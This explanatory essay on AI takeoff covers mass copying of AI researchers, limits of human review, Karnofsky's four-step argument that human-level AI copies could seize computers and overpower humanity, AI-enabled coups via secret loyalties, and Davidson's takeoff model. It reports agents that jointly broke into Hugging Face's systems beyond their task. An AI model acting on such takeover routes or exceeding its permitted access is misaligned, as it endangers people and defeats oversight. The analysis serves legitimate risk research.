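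Chan and colleagues suggest that feedback between AI and research might be stronger than the usual estimates imply, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius. Those estimates convert an improvement in ability into a proportional number of extra researchers, which undervalues the improvement if greater ability makes new kinds of discovery possible. But if numbers can't make up for ability, a huge workforce of copies is also less likely to achieve a breakthrough that no single copy could have made.

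*TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts judge which experiments are worth running. Better judgement gets more progress out of the same experimental compute. On the latest trend in the paper's data, this gain doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. When the researchers put that rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the share of simulations in which better judgement alone kept speeding up AI research rose from 51% to 88%. They had to make assumptions about parts of research judgement that they didn't measure, and the trend may not continue.

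Numbers matter more in the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), where higher inference efficiency acts like population growth for the AI workforce. Greater capability raises potential research capacity but adds no labour. Because new ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size can't sustain exponential progress in this model, however capable it becomes. *TasteVal* gives some reason to doubt that capability alone is so limited, since choosing better experiments makes research more productive without enlarging the workforce. A laboratory can also improve both efficiency and capability.

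### What copies can do that people can't

If a new employee needs three months to learn a large project, a company that wants 1,000 people on it has to pay for a combined 250 years of learning. With AI, one copy can read the project's files, and the company can then start 999 more copies that already know what the first one learned. Trammell notes that new instances can begin with the same trained model and background information, and can share code and records of experiments, without years of education or onboarding.

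The company can also spread improvements by copying the model. If it trains a better version on the results of many copies' work, every copy of that version has the improvements. People learn from colleagues too, but each person has to learn separately. The copies needn't be identical, and Amodei imagines groups of them with extra training in particular tasks. Trammell adds that AIs working as researchers presumably won't be tempted to leave and start a rival company.

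Trammell expects these advantages to cause a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. The advantages don't make experiments finish sooner, and the other 999 copies inherit any mistake in the first copy's understanding of a project.

### How much of the work could people check?

Suppose 1,000 human reviewers check the work of AI copies that run 24 hours a day at human speed. Each reviewer works eight hours a day and can check ten hours of AI output in one hour, or 80 hours of output a day.

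hours of output per reviewer per day = number of copies × 24 ÷ 1,000

| Copies | Output per reviewer per day | Share the reviewers can check | Reviewers needed to check it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 hours | all of it | 300 |
| 1 million | 24,000 hours | 1 hour in 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 billion | 24 million hours | 1 hour in 300,000 | 300 million |

If the copies ran at ten times human speed, they would produce ten times as much work to check. The reviewers could then check only a third of what even 1,000 copies produced.

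Reviewers could check a random sample instead, which works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. Suppose that one hour of output in a million contains a serious violation of the copies' instructions. A million copies would commit 24 violations a day. The reviewers, who together check 80,000 hours a day, would find one about every twelve or thirteen days, and about 300 would occur in that time. With a billion copies, they would find one just as often, but about 300,000 would occur in that time.

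Finding a fault in one copy is more useful than finding one in a human worker, because the other copies probably share it and the developer may be able to remove it from all of them by retraining the model. Reviewers would also do better to concentrate on the riskiest actions than to sample at random. But beyond a few thousand copies, AI would have to do most of the checking, and a reviewer that is a copy of the same model may overlook the same faults. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

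### Could human-level AI defeat humanity by numbers alone?

Karnofsky argued in his Cold Takes essay that AI of roughly human ability could be enough to defeat humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Other writers on the dangers of AI have often imagined a machine far cleverer than any person, able to invent new weapons and outplan every government. Karnofsky leaves aside why AI would attack people and asks what would happen if AI systems with human-like skills in research and planning did coordinate to do so. His argument has four steps.

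1. Whoever builds the first human-level AI can soon run several hundred million copies of it.
2. Those copies can earn money and improve their own software, which pays for still more copies, until their economy may be as large as the human one.
3. They gain control of some computers that people can't shut down.
4. From there they build up resources and equipment until they can overpower everyone else.

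He says the first few hundred million copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. These figures depend on the number of copies. Chan and colleagues' 20 million researcher-equivalents would be only 0.4% of the working-age population, though still more than six times the US armed forces. If human-level AI were scarce at first, as in Greenblatt's example of 20,000 human-equivalents, the argument would not apply until costs fell.

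**Would the copies share aims?** Karnofsky assumes that they would, and much of his argument depends on it. The assumption has some support, because copies of one model have the same training and so tend to behave alike in the same situation. Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez in a podcast interview recorded in September 2025 that a few companies with a million copies each of their best models would amount to about ten minds. But similar characters don't guarantee a common purpose. Two identical salespeople who work for rival firms still compete for customers, and copies with different instructions and information may also pursue different goals. Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, thinks that arguments for inevitable takeover wrongly assume that an AI model pursues one coherent, narrow goal. He describes real models as much more complicated psychologically,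 and their behaviour changes with circumstances.

But AIs can coordinate without agreeing to overthrow anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests acted together outside their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents were involved and that they pursued goals none could have achieved alone. This makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination easier to believe, but it is weak evidence that AIs would share a lasting aim of defeating people.

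**What could AIs do without bodies?** Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a vast population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He expects that AI could recruit human allies, earn money, and operate robots and other equipment remotely. Amodei points out that people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

In his conversation with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described how AI in a data centre might gain physical power through ordinary business. Its owners could convert car factories to make robots. Until they had enough robots, they could pay millions of unskilled workers and have AI guide them through each task by phone. But he was talking about superintelligence, and he expected physical production to be more of a bottleneck than learning to control the robots. Human-level copies would presumably need longer, which would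 give people more time to notice and respond. A lack of bodies therefore slows Karnofsky's fourth step but doesn't rule it out.

**Could people switch them off?** Every copy needs chips and electricity, and in an early takeoff most of these would be in data centres that companies own and governments can reach. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the copies, but he thinks a large population could find some way to protect itself. He also expects some warning signs, but doubts that they would be enough. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. The analogy shows how a warning might come too late, but not how likely that is. It is also imperfect, because the copies, unlike human rebels, would depend on a power supply that their opponents control, at least at the start.

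Keeping the number of copies small would help less than it seems to. Karnofsky argues that even if people ran human-level AI on only a small part of the world's chips, a single copy that escaped control could rent or break into more computers and multiply. The danger would then depend on how well everyone else protected their computers.

**Would other AI systems defend people?** Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among companies and governments would help if their AI systems were willing to coordinate against people. If all of them were, nobody would have an AI on their side. If only some systems were hostile, the others might defend people, but Amodei gives several reasons not to rely on this. Similar training methods may fail in similar ways, and most systems may derive from a very small number of models. Even a few hostile copies could do great damage with technologies that favour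 the attacker. People could depend on AI defenders only if the defenders were different enough from the attackers not to share their faults, and if the people in charge knew this before the attack.

The arithmetic in the first of the four steps is the easiest to defend, although the number of copies may be smaller than Karnofsky thought. The other steps become more likely as the copies multiply and the economy comes to depend on them. His argument shows that AI could threaten everyone without superior intelligence, but it includes no estimate of how likely the copies would be to turn on people.

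### What if a few people direct all the copies?

If copies do exactly what they are told, any threat comes from whoever gives the orders. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to run the state, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. Even dictators depend on others to stay in power, according to the forum summary of *AI-enabled coups*. But Kokotajlo said in his interview with Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AI systems will no longer need humans.

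In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects most likely to try, and they think it could happen even in established democracies. AI that replaced soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law. Someone with access to a system's training might give it a secret loyalty, which every copy a government later used would share. A few senior people could also have sole access to AI that surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack.

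This argument applies even if AI is obedient. It depends on there being many copies that are good at the particular work a coup requires. One obedient AI military planner would give a general some useful advice, but a million copies could do the work of the staff who might otherwise have reported the plot. Amodei worries about the same loss of human cooperation with armed drones, where too few "fingers on the button" could allow a handful of people to operate an army.

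The main reply is that nobody would control all the AI. Several companies build leading models, and others release open ones. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of capability could help preserve checks on power. They cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson, whose title puts the best open models four months behind the best closed ones. At today's pace, a four-month lead is too short for one company to leave everyone behind. But if AI sped up only the leader's research tenfold, the leader would make more progress in four months than it now makes in three years. Amodei fears this kind of runaway advantage.

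Open models also equalise ability more than they equalise numbers. A citizen who downloads one may be able to run a single copy at home, while a company or government with a large data centre can run millions of copies of the same model. Opponents would need comparable access to chips to balance that workforce. Rival companies and governments are more likely to have it than individuals, so competition among a few large developers is a better check on a coup than open models alone, though a weaker one if those developers all answer to the same government. Wider access would also give capable AI to people who want to cause harm.

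Davidson and colleagues propose spreading access to advanced AI without necessarily releasing everything to the public. AI projects could share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders and have auditors look for secret loyalties, and governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. These precautions might also reduce the danger of AI seizing power for itself. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone using AI to take over a country would have to trust it to do so, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control.

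## How long from partial to full automation?

An AI takeover and an AI-assisted coup both depend on AI that can do almost all the work people do. Premise 1 is that such AI will follow soon after AI that can do only part of it. In 2023 Davidson built an economic model, the Full Takeoff Model, to estimate how soon. The median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

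*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces the model to two earlier lines of work. One is the Cotra forecast that Karnofsky took his inputs from. The other is a family of economic models, including one by Aghion, Jones and Jones, of what happens when machines can do some tasks but not others.

### Putting the tasks in order

In Davidson's model, takeoff is the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year, about half of world output, so 1% of cognitive tasks corresponds to about $500 billion of pay. The *Takeoff speeds report* also tracks which tasks AI can perform. A task counts if one copy can do it, even if there are too few copies to automate it.

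The model then ranks tasks by the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do them. Requirements are in FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, so a better algorithm counts as extra FLOP. With Davidson's best guesses, the ranking looks like this:

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective compute in the largest training run |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ FLOP |
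| 20% | 10³² FLOP |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ FLOP |
| 100% | 10³⁶ FLOP |

The last requirement is 10,000 times the one for 20%. Davidson calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap. The length of takeoff is roughly the size of the gap divided by how fast developers cross it.

### How fast would people cross the gap?

The largest training run when Davidson wrote used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even the 20% mark was tens of millions of times away. He assumed that growth would pick up at a moment he calls "wake-up", when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks and investors and governments see what it could be worth. After that, he expected four things to happen even if AI did none of the research:

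- The share of the world's AI computing that goes into the largest training run triples every year, until it can't rise any further.
- World spending on AI computing doubles about every three years.
- The computation a dollar buys doubles about every three years at first, then faster.
- Training algorithms double in efficiency about every 2.2 years.

The last two rates come from the history of research spending. Each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubled, computation per dollar doubled about five times. Each time cumulative spending on software research doubled, efficiency doubled only about 1.25 times, though the software data were much less reliable.

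Together the four make effective compute grow about fivefold a year, or 0.7 factors of ten. Once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips, growth drops to about 0.4 factors of ten a year. A 10,000-fold gap is four factors of ten. If the rising share of chips supplies one of them, the rest take

3 factors of ten ÷ 0.4 factors of ten per year = 7.5 years

Davidson rounds this to eight years. His more detailed simulation of human investment, which includes bottlenecks that this calculation leaves out, gives about 12 years.

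### What happens when AI does part of the research?

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research programme. The researchers can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human effort. If AI does at least as much on its half as people did, the programme makes progress at least twice as fast. Extra copies speed it up further, but they have to wait for the people doing the rest. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, Davidson's formulas are

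smallest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

largest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

The largest speed-up assumes unlimited copies, and the exponent of 3 reflects his guess about how much unautomated tasks slow down the others. Automating 20% of tasks makes research 1.25 to 2 times as fast, automating half makes it 2 to 8 times as fast, and automating three-quarters, 4 to 64 times. These gains are immediate, and they shrink as researchers use up the easier discoveries.

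In the full model, some research tasks also need laboratory equipment or computing for experiments, which more thinking can't replace. Even so, with Davidson's best guesses, adding automation cuts takeoff from 12 years to about 5.

His median is lower still, for two reasons. He ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range, and rejected combinations that implied the AI of the time could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and the median takeoff to about four years. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which lowered the median takeoff to three years.

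| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | 20th | Median | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Simulation, AI and chip research only | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, all cognitive tasks | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, AI and chip research only | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

Takeoff is longer in the research rows because it starts earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive work, it may already do most AI research. Davidson's own estimates are more spread out than the simulation's results because he allows for sudden jumps in ability and for ordinary delays in building and using AI.

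### Which inputs matter most?

The compute needed for full automation has the largest effect on the length of takeoff. If full automation takes only a thousand times the compute of today's largest training run, the compute gap between partial and full automation can't be more than a thousandfold. A lower requirement also means that developers reach partial automation while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can close much of the gap by using more chips. When Davidson lowered his median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

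The size of the gap is the second most important input, followed by how much faster research goes when its workforce doubles and how much software improves for a given research effort. Three inputs matter less: how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much unautomated tasks slow research down, and the extent to which thinking longer can make up for a smaller training run.

The two most important inputs are also among the least certain, because nobody has trained an AI that can do everything or knows what it would take to train one.

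### The same gap at today's growth rates

Effective compute has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. Epoch AI's trend figures have the computing in leading training runs growing four- to fivefold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Taking the lower figure for computing gives a growth rate of 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold rise then takes

log 10,000 ÷ log 12 = 4 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 3.7 years

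At the same rate, a tenfold gap would take 11 months to close, and a hundred-millionfold gap, the top of Davidson's range, would take 7.4 years.

This calculation leaves out any extra help from AI as it improves. The simplest way to add it is to divide the gap into four tenfold steps and assume that AI can do 20% of the work on algorithms at the start of the first step, 40% at the start of the second, and so on. I use only the smallest speed-up, 1 ÷ (1 − x), where x is the share of the work AI can do, and apply it only to algorithms, so computing still grows fourfold a year.

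| Step | Work on algorithms AI can do at the start | Speed-up of that work | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 20% | 1.25 times | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Second tenfold | 40% | 1.67 times | 25-fold | 9 months |
| Third tenfold | 60% | 2.5 times | 62-fold | 7 months |
| Fourth tenfold | 80% | 5 times | 970-fold | 4 months |

The whole rise takes about two years and five months instead of three years and eight months. With the largest speed-ups, it would take about 14 months, but the last step would last only six days, far too little time to train a new model.

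Progress could well be slower than in the table. Good ideas get harder to find, and part of today's growth comes from increases in spending that can't continue at this rate. If spending stopped growing and only chips and algorithms improved, with chips giving about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year. Crossing the gap would then take 6.4 years without extra help from AI.

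### Is 10,000-fold a good guess?

Davidson estimates the gap from several kinds of weak evidence rather than from a theory. He gives each kind a weight from 1 to 5 in the *Takeoff speeds report* and settles on a figure in the middle.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds some kinds of task much easier than others | about 100,000-fold | 4 |
| How much AI improves within one kind of task as training grows | about 100,000-fold | 3 |
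| Some tasks may need training on much longer pieces of work | more than 100,000-fold | 2 |
| Differences in brain size between animals | about 1,000-fold | 2 |
| Differences in brain size between people | 100- to 1,000-fold | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | smaller than the rest suggests | 4 |

The remaining considerations set limits. The gap has to fit between what AI can already do and whatever full automation requires.

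The human-brain estimate shows how rough this evidence is. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 increases of 10%, which would add roughly 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and 155. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the compute gap would be about a hundredfold. Davidson calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. It extends small differences between people far beyond anything observed, and it treats ability as a single scale, even though a calculator can multiply numbers no person could handle mentally and do nothing else.

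Uneven abilities like this are the best reason to expect a wide gap. AI might take over 20% of cognitive work by being very good at tasks with plenty of training data and easily checked answers, long before it could do the rest.

However, the difficulty of automating only part of a job suggests a shorter gap between partial and full automation. Imagine 100 basic skills and many jobs, each of which needs 90 of them. If an employer can't use AI until it has 80 of the 90, AI could learn dozens of skills without changing any job much. Soon afterwards it could do most jobs completely, even if it acquired its skills one at a time.

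Computers took decades to go from beating weak human players to beating champions at chess, Go and draughts, which is a reason to doubt short estimates. Davidson answers that investment in those programs grew slowly and that AI wasn't helping to write them. Much of that time was also spent surpassing amateurs, whereas the economy depends on people good enough to be paid. He estimates that a modern Go program can improve from intermediate amateur to world champion with four to nine doublings of training compute, or 16 to about 500 times as much. That is well below 10,000 times, but Go is only one task.

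The estimate is therefore an informed judgement, and a gap ten times larger or smaller would not be surprising. With twelvefold growth a year, each factor of ten lengthens or shortens the time from partial to full automation by about 11 months, not counting any speed-up from AI.

### Can gradual progress still be fast?

In the four-step table, AI's share of the work on algorithms rises from 20% to 80% in even steps of 20 percentage points. Each step builds on the one before, but the last tenfold increase takes less than half as long as the first. A government tracking only the share of tasks that AI could do would see steady progress but would have less time to respond to each new level.

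Davidson's simulations follow the same pattern. These are the median times in which each quantity would double at various points before full automation:

| Years before full automation | Computation per dollar | Efficiency of algorithms | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
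| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, from a 2018 essay, uses the last column. A four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling begins, and an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. The idea is that people would live through a period of rapid but still manageable change before the most extreme change arrived.

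The *Takeoff speeds report* expresses this as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counts ratios of 2 or less as slow and 4 or more as fast. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, but put the chance of one above 8 at more than 20%.

The four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3, and those since 1913 had ratios below 2. A ratio of 4 would therefore be a sharper change than the Industrial Revolution, although a ratio that large may have occurred around the beginning of farming.

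If we interpolate between the table's rows, Davidson's medians fall almost exactly on Christiano's dividing line. The first four-year doubling would end a few months after the first one-year doubling began. This check is rough because the medians don't all come from the same simulation and the model leaves out delays in deploying AI.

Christiano and Davidson expect progress to be mostly continuous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a sudden jump is likely. In his view, a new way of building AI could work so much better than the old ones that trends in compute would stop being a useful guide. His best-known example is human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees don't build cities or spacecraft.

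Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for engineering, whereas AI developers deliberately pursue useful abilities, so they would probably find and sell weaker versions first. This is a good reason to expect warning signs, but it doesn't rule out a discovery that nobody was looking for. Davidson gave about a 6% chance that AI near human level would make a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. His model can mimic some jumps by making the gap very small, but it can't predict a new kind of AI.

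If progress is gradual but fast, governments can prepare measures in advance and act when AI reaches an agreed level. If a sudden jump is likely, AI may look harmless just before it, and measures tied to an agreed level would come too late.

### Would people use AI as soon as they could?

"Could readily automate" describes what would be possible and profitable. If a hospital could replace half of its paperwork with AI within a year, that half counts as automatable even if the hospital decides not to replace it or a regulator forbids it. The simulated growth in world output is therefore probably too fast, as Davidson acknowledges.

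He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer rules and don't have to win over customers. AI could therefore speed up its own development while the rest of the economy looked fairly normal. He thinks the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone could be many years shorter than the model predicts. AI could even become able to kill everyone before it adds that much.

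The time available to act may also be shorter than the time from 20% to 100%. In his strongest case for a fast takeoff, Davidson points out that clear warnings about dangerous AI would probably come some time after the 20% mark, and that AI could become dangerous enough to disempower people before it reached 100%.

### Where is today's AI on the scale?

In 2023 Davidson put AI's share of the world's cognitive work below 1%, because estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and 1% would be worth $500 billion. A 20% share would be worth about $10 trillion a year. World output is around $100 trillion and grows by 3%, so it gains only $3 trillion a year from all causes, and AI is clearly not yet doing 20% of the work.

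But that evidence only shows how much companies use AI, which may be able to do considerably more. AI could probably readily automate a larger share of AI research than of the economy, since it already writes most of the code at leading developers. Writing code is only part of research, however, and nobody has measured what share of all research tasks AI could readily automate. The scale also covers only tasks people did in 2020, so if people move into new kinds of work that AI can't do, AI could reach 100% without being able to do everything.

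The forecast date depends heavily on how capable AI is now. With Davidson's original inputs, full automation arrives around 2040. Replacing his growth rates with Epoch AI's newer ones brings it forward to late 2034. If we also assume that AI could readily automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks by late 2024, full automation would need only about 2 × 10³² FLOP and would arrive around 2028. The 2.5% is a guess, and anything from 1% to 10% would be defensible.

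### What have forecasters changed since 2023?

One problem with the original model is the curve that links compute to tasks. Raising the estimate for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while leaving the 20% mark where it was, makes the first 5% of tasks about twelve times easier to automate, although nothing about those tasks has changed. In the model, this brings the surge of investment forward by more than two years.

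The curve also affects Davidson's conclusion that a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival if full automation is equally hard in both cases. When the gap is wide, AI that can do part of the work appears sooner and starts helping sooner. This follows if the other inputs stay the same, but they might not. A shortage of good training data could make the later tasks harder and also discourage investors, making takeoff both slower and later.

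Davidson also assumed how fast investment would grow. In Epoch AI's newer model, *GATE* (2025), investors respond to the profits they expect from automation, and it is costly to expand chip production and other capital quickly. Under conservative assumptions about research, the world could still assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. That result is about when automation arrives, so it is compatible with either a short or a long takeoff. It also depends on the assumption that every task can be automated with enough compute and innovation, which is much of what sceptics dispute.

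In December 2025, by contrast, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. If that is right, the speed-ups in the four-step table are too high, and crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take closer to 3.7 years than 2.4. More of the acceleration would then come after AI could do all of the research.

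## Could automated research make AI superhuman within months?

Premise 3 is that an AI workforce would speed up AI research enough for superhuman AI to follow quickly. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't.

### The feedback equation

Economists use an equation by Charles Jones (1995) to describe how research effort turns into better technology. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

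dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If A doubles, a laboratory can get the same results from half the computing power.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
- E is the research effort, counted in researcher-equivalents.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes A rise twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
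- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, A rises by the same amount every month, so its percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

With human researchers, E depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on A, because a laboratory whose software runs twice as efficiently can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. So E = k × A, where k is a fixed number that depends on how many chips the laboratory has. The growth rate then becomes

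growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress keeps accelerating. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually divide the two numbers and call the result r, the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ β

r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1, software improves exponentially at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it still improves, but by a smaller percentage each month. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits what any software can get out of a chip.

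### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values are averages across three fields of AI research, based on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

With these values, if the workforce stayed the same, the growth rate would fall by about half each time software quality doubled. A 65% larger workforce would offset that. But the AI workforce has grown by 100%, so the growth rate rises by about 31%, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

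The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency.

| Doubling of software quality | Time it takes | Time since full automation | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2-fold |
| Third | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8-fold |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32-fold |
| Seventh | 0.9 months | 16 months | 128-fold |
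| Ninth | 0.5 months | 17 months | 512-fold |

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software would improve as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year. The average speedup over the whole 17 months would be smaller, since the laboratory's nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace.

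The equation then predicts infinitely many doublings within the following two months, because each doubling is shorter than the one before. This can't happen, and Chan and colleagues don't believe it, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The example is therefore most useful for the first year or so, before the doublings become implausibly short.

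It may also start too slowly, because it assumes that the first doubling takes as long as a doubling does today, although the AI workforce would be thousands of times larger than a laboratory's present research staff. All the times in the table are proportional to that first doubling, so if it took one month instead of 4.5, the nine doublings would take less than four months. It is uncertain how much the extra workers would help, because research is hard to divide among so many.

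### From 20 million to a billion

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how soon a single company could have a billion AI researchers. The calculation, which Chan and colleagues did not make themselves, combines their growth figures with their range for the starting workforce. It assumes that the company uses every software improvement to run more copies on a fixed stock of chips.

Growing from 20 million researcher-equivalents to a billion means growing 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings. At a steady pace these take

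5.6 × 4.5 months ≈ 25 months

With each doubling taking 76% as long as the last, they take

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^5.6) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 15 months

| Researcher-equivalents at the start | Doublings to reach a billion | At a steady pace | With acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 9.0 | 40 months | 17 months |
| 20 million | 5.6 | 25 months | 15 months |
| 200 million | 2.3 | 10 months | 9 months |

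The size of the first workforce matters a great deal at a steady pace but less with acceleration, when a company that starts with a hundredth as many researchers reaches a billion only about eight months later. Even one that starts with 20,000 gets there in under 19 months, because the equation puts all the later doublings in the last few weeks. The right-hand column is therefore less reliable for small starting numbers, which need more doublings.

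The figures in the steady-pace column don't depend on r being above 1, and they leave out new chips. If the company's computing power also tripled every year, the 25 months in the middle row would fall to 16. The company could therefore reach a billion researcher-equivalents within a year and a half without any acceleration, if software keeps improving at today's rate and the company uses all the gains to run more copies. For comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

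### How well do researchers know r?

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They compared how fast research effort had grown with how fast software had improved in each field. If effort doubled every two years and software quality doubled every year, r would be 2. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort and relied on earlier estimates of how much more efficient the software had become.

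Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli compares some of them with other published figures. One comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), whose *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* drew attention to r as the deciding number. Others come from a 2024 paper by Erdil and colleagues and from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

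| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

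Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. Among Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate is the lowest. Chess also has some of the best data, because the ratings of chess programs record progress over time, while researchers have only an average rate of improvement for the other fields. But chess programs are very different from today's language models, so the chess estimate may not be a better guide despite its better data.

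Papers are a crude measure of research, so Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training methods became about three times as efficient each year. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget. Expressed as continuous growth rates, with staff taking the remaining third, these figures give

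r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is just below the threshold, and limited computing is a larger problem. The research effort in this formula includes computing for experiments, and full automation would multiply the AI workforce but not the chips. Ho and Whitfill show that if extra researchers can only partly make up for a lack of computing, and computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, r falls to a third of its estimated value. Their estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates would also be below 1.

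Chan and colleagues leave this correction out of their example and treat experiments as a separate, unsettled issue. This omission makes a very large difference. Only r changes in the next table, with β kept at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time from 20 million to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (the average in Chan and colleagues' example, divided by three) | 46% longer | 6 years |
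| 0.8 | 15% longer | 3 years |
| 1 | the same | 25 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 19 months |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues' example) | 24% shorter | 15 months |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 9 months |

If r is below 1, the acceleration can't sustain itself, but AI would still improve a good deal. Even in the slowest row, the workforce grows 50-fold in six years with no new chips.

### Why the estimates may be too high or too low

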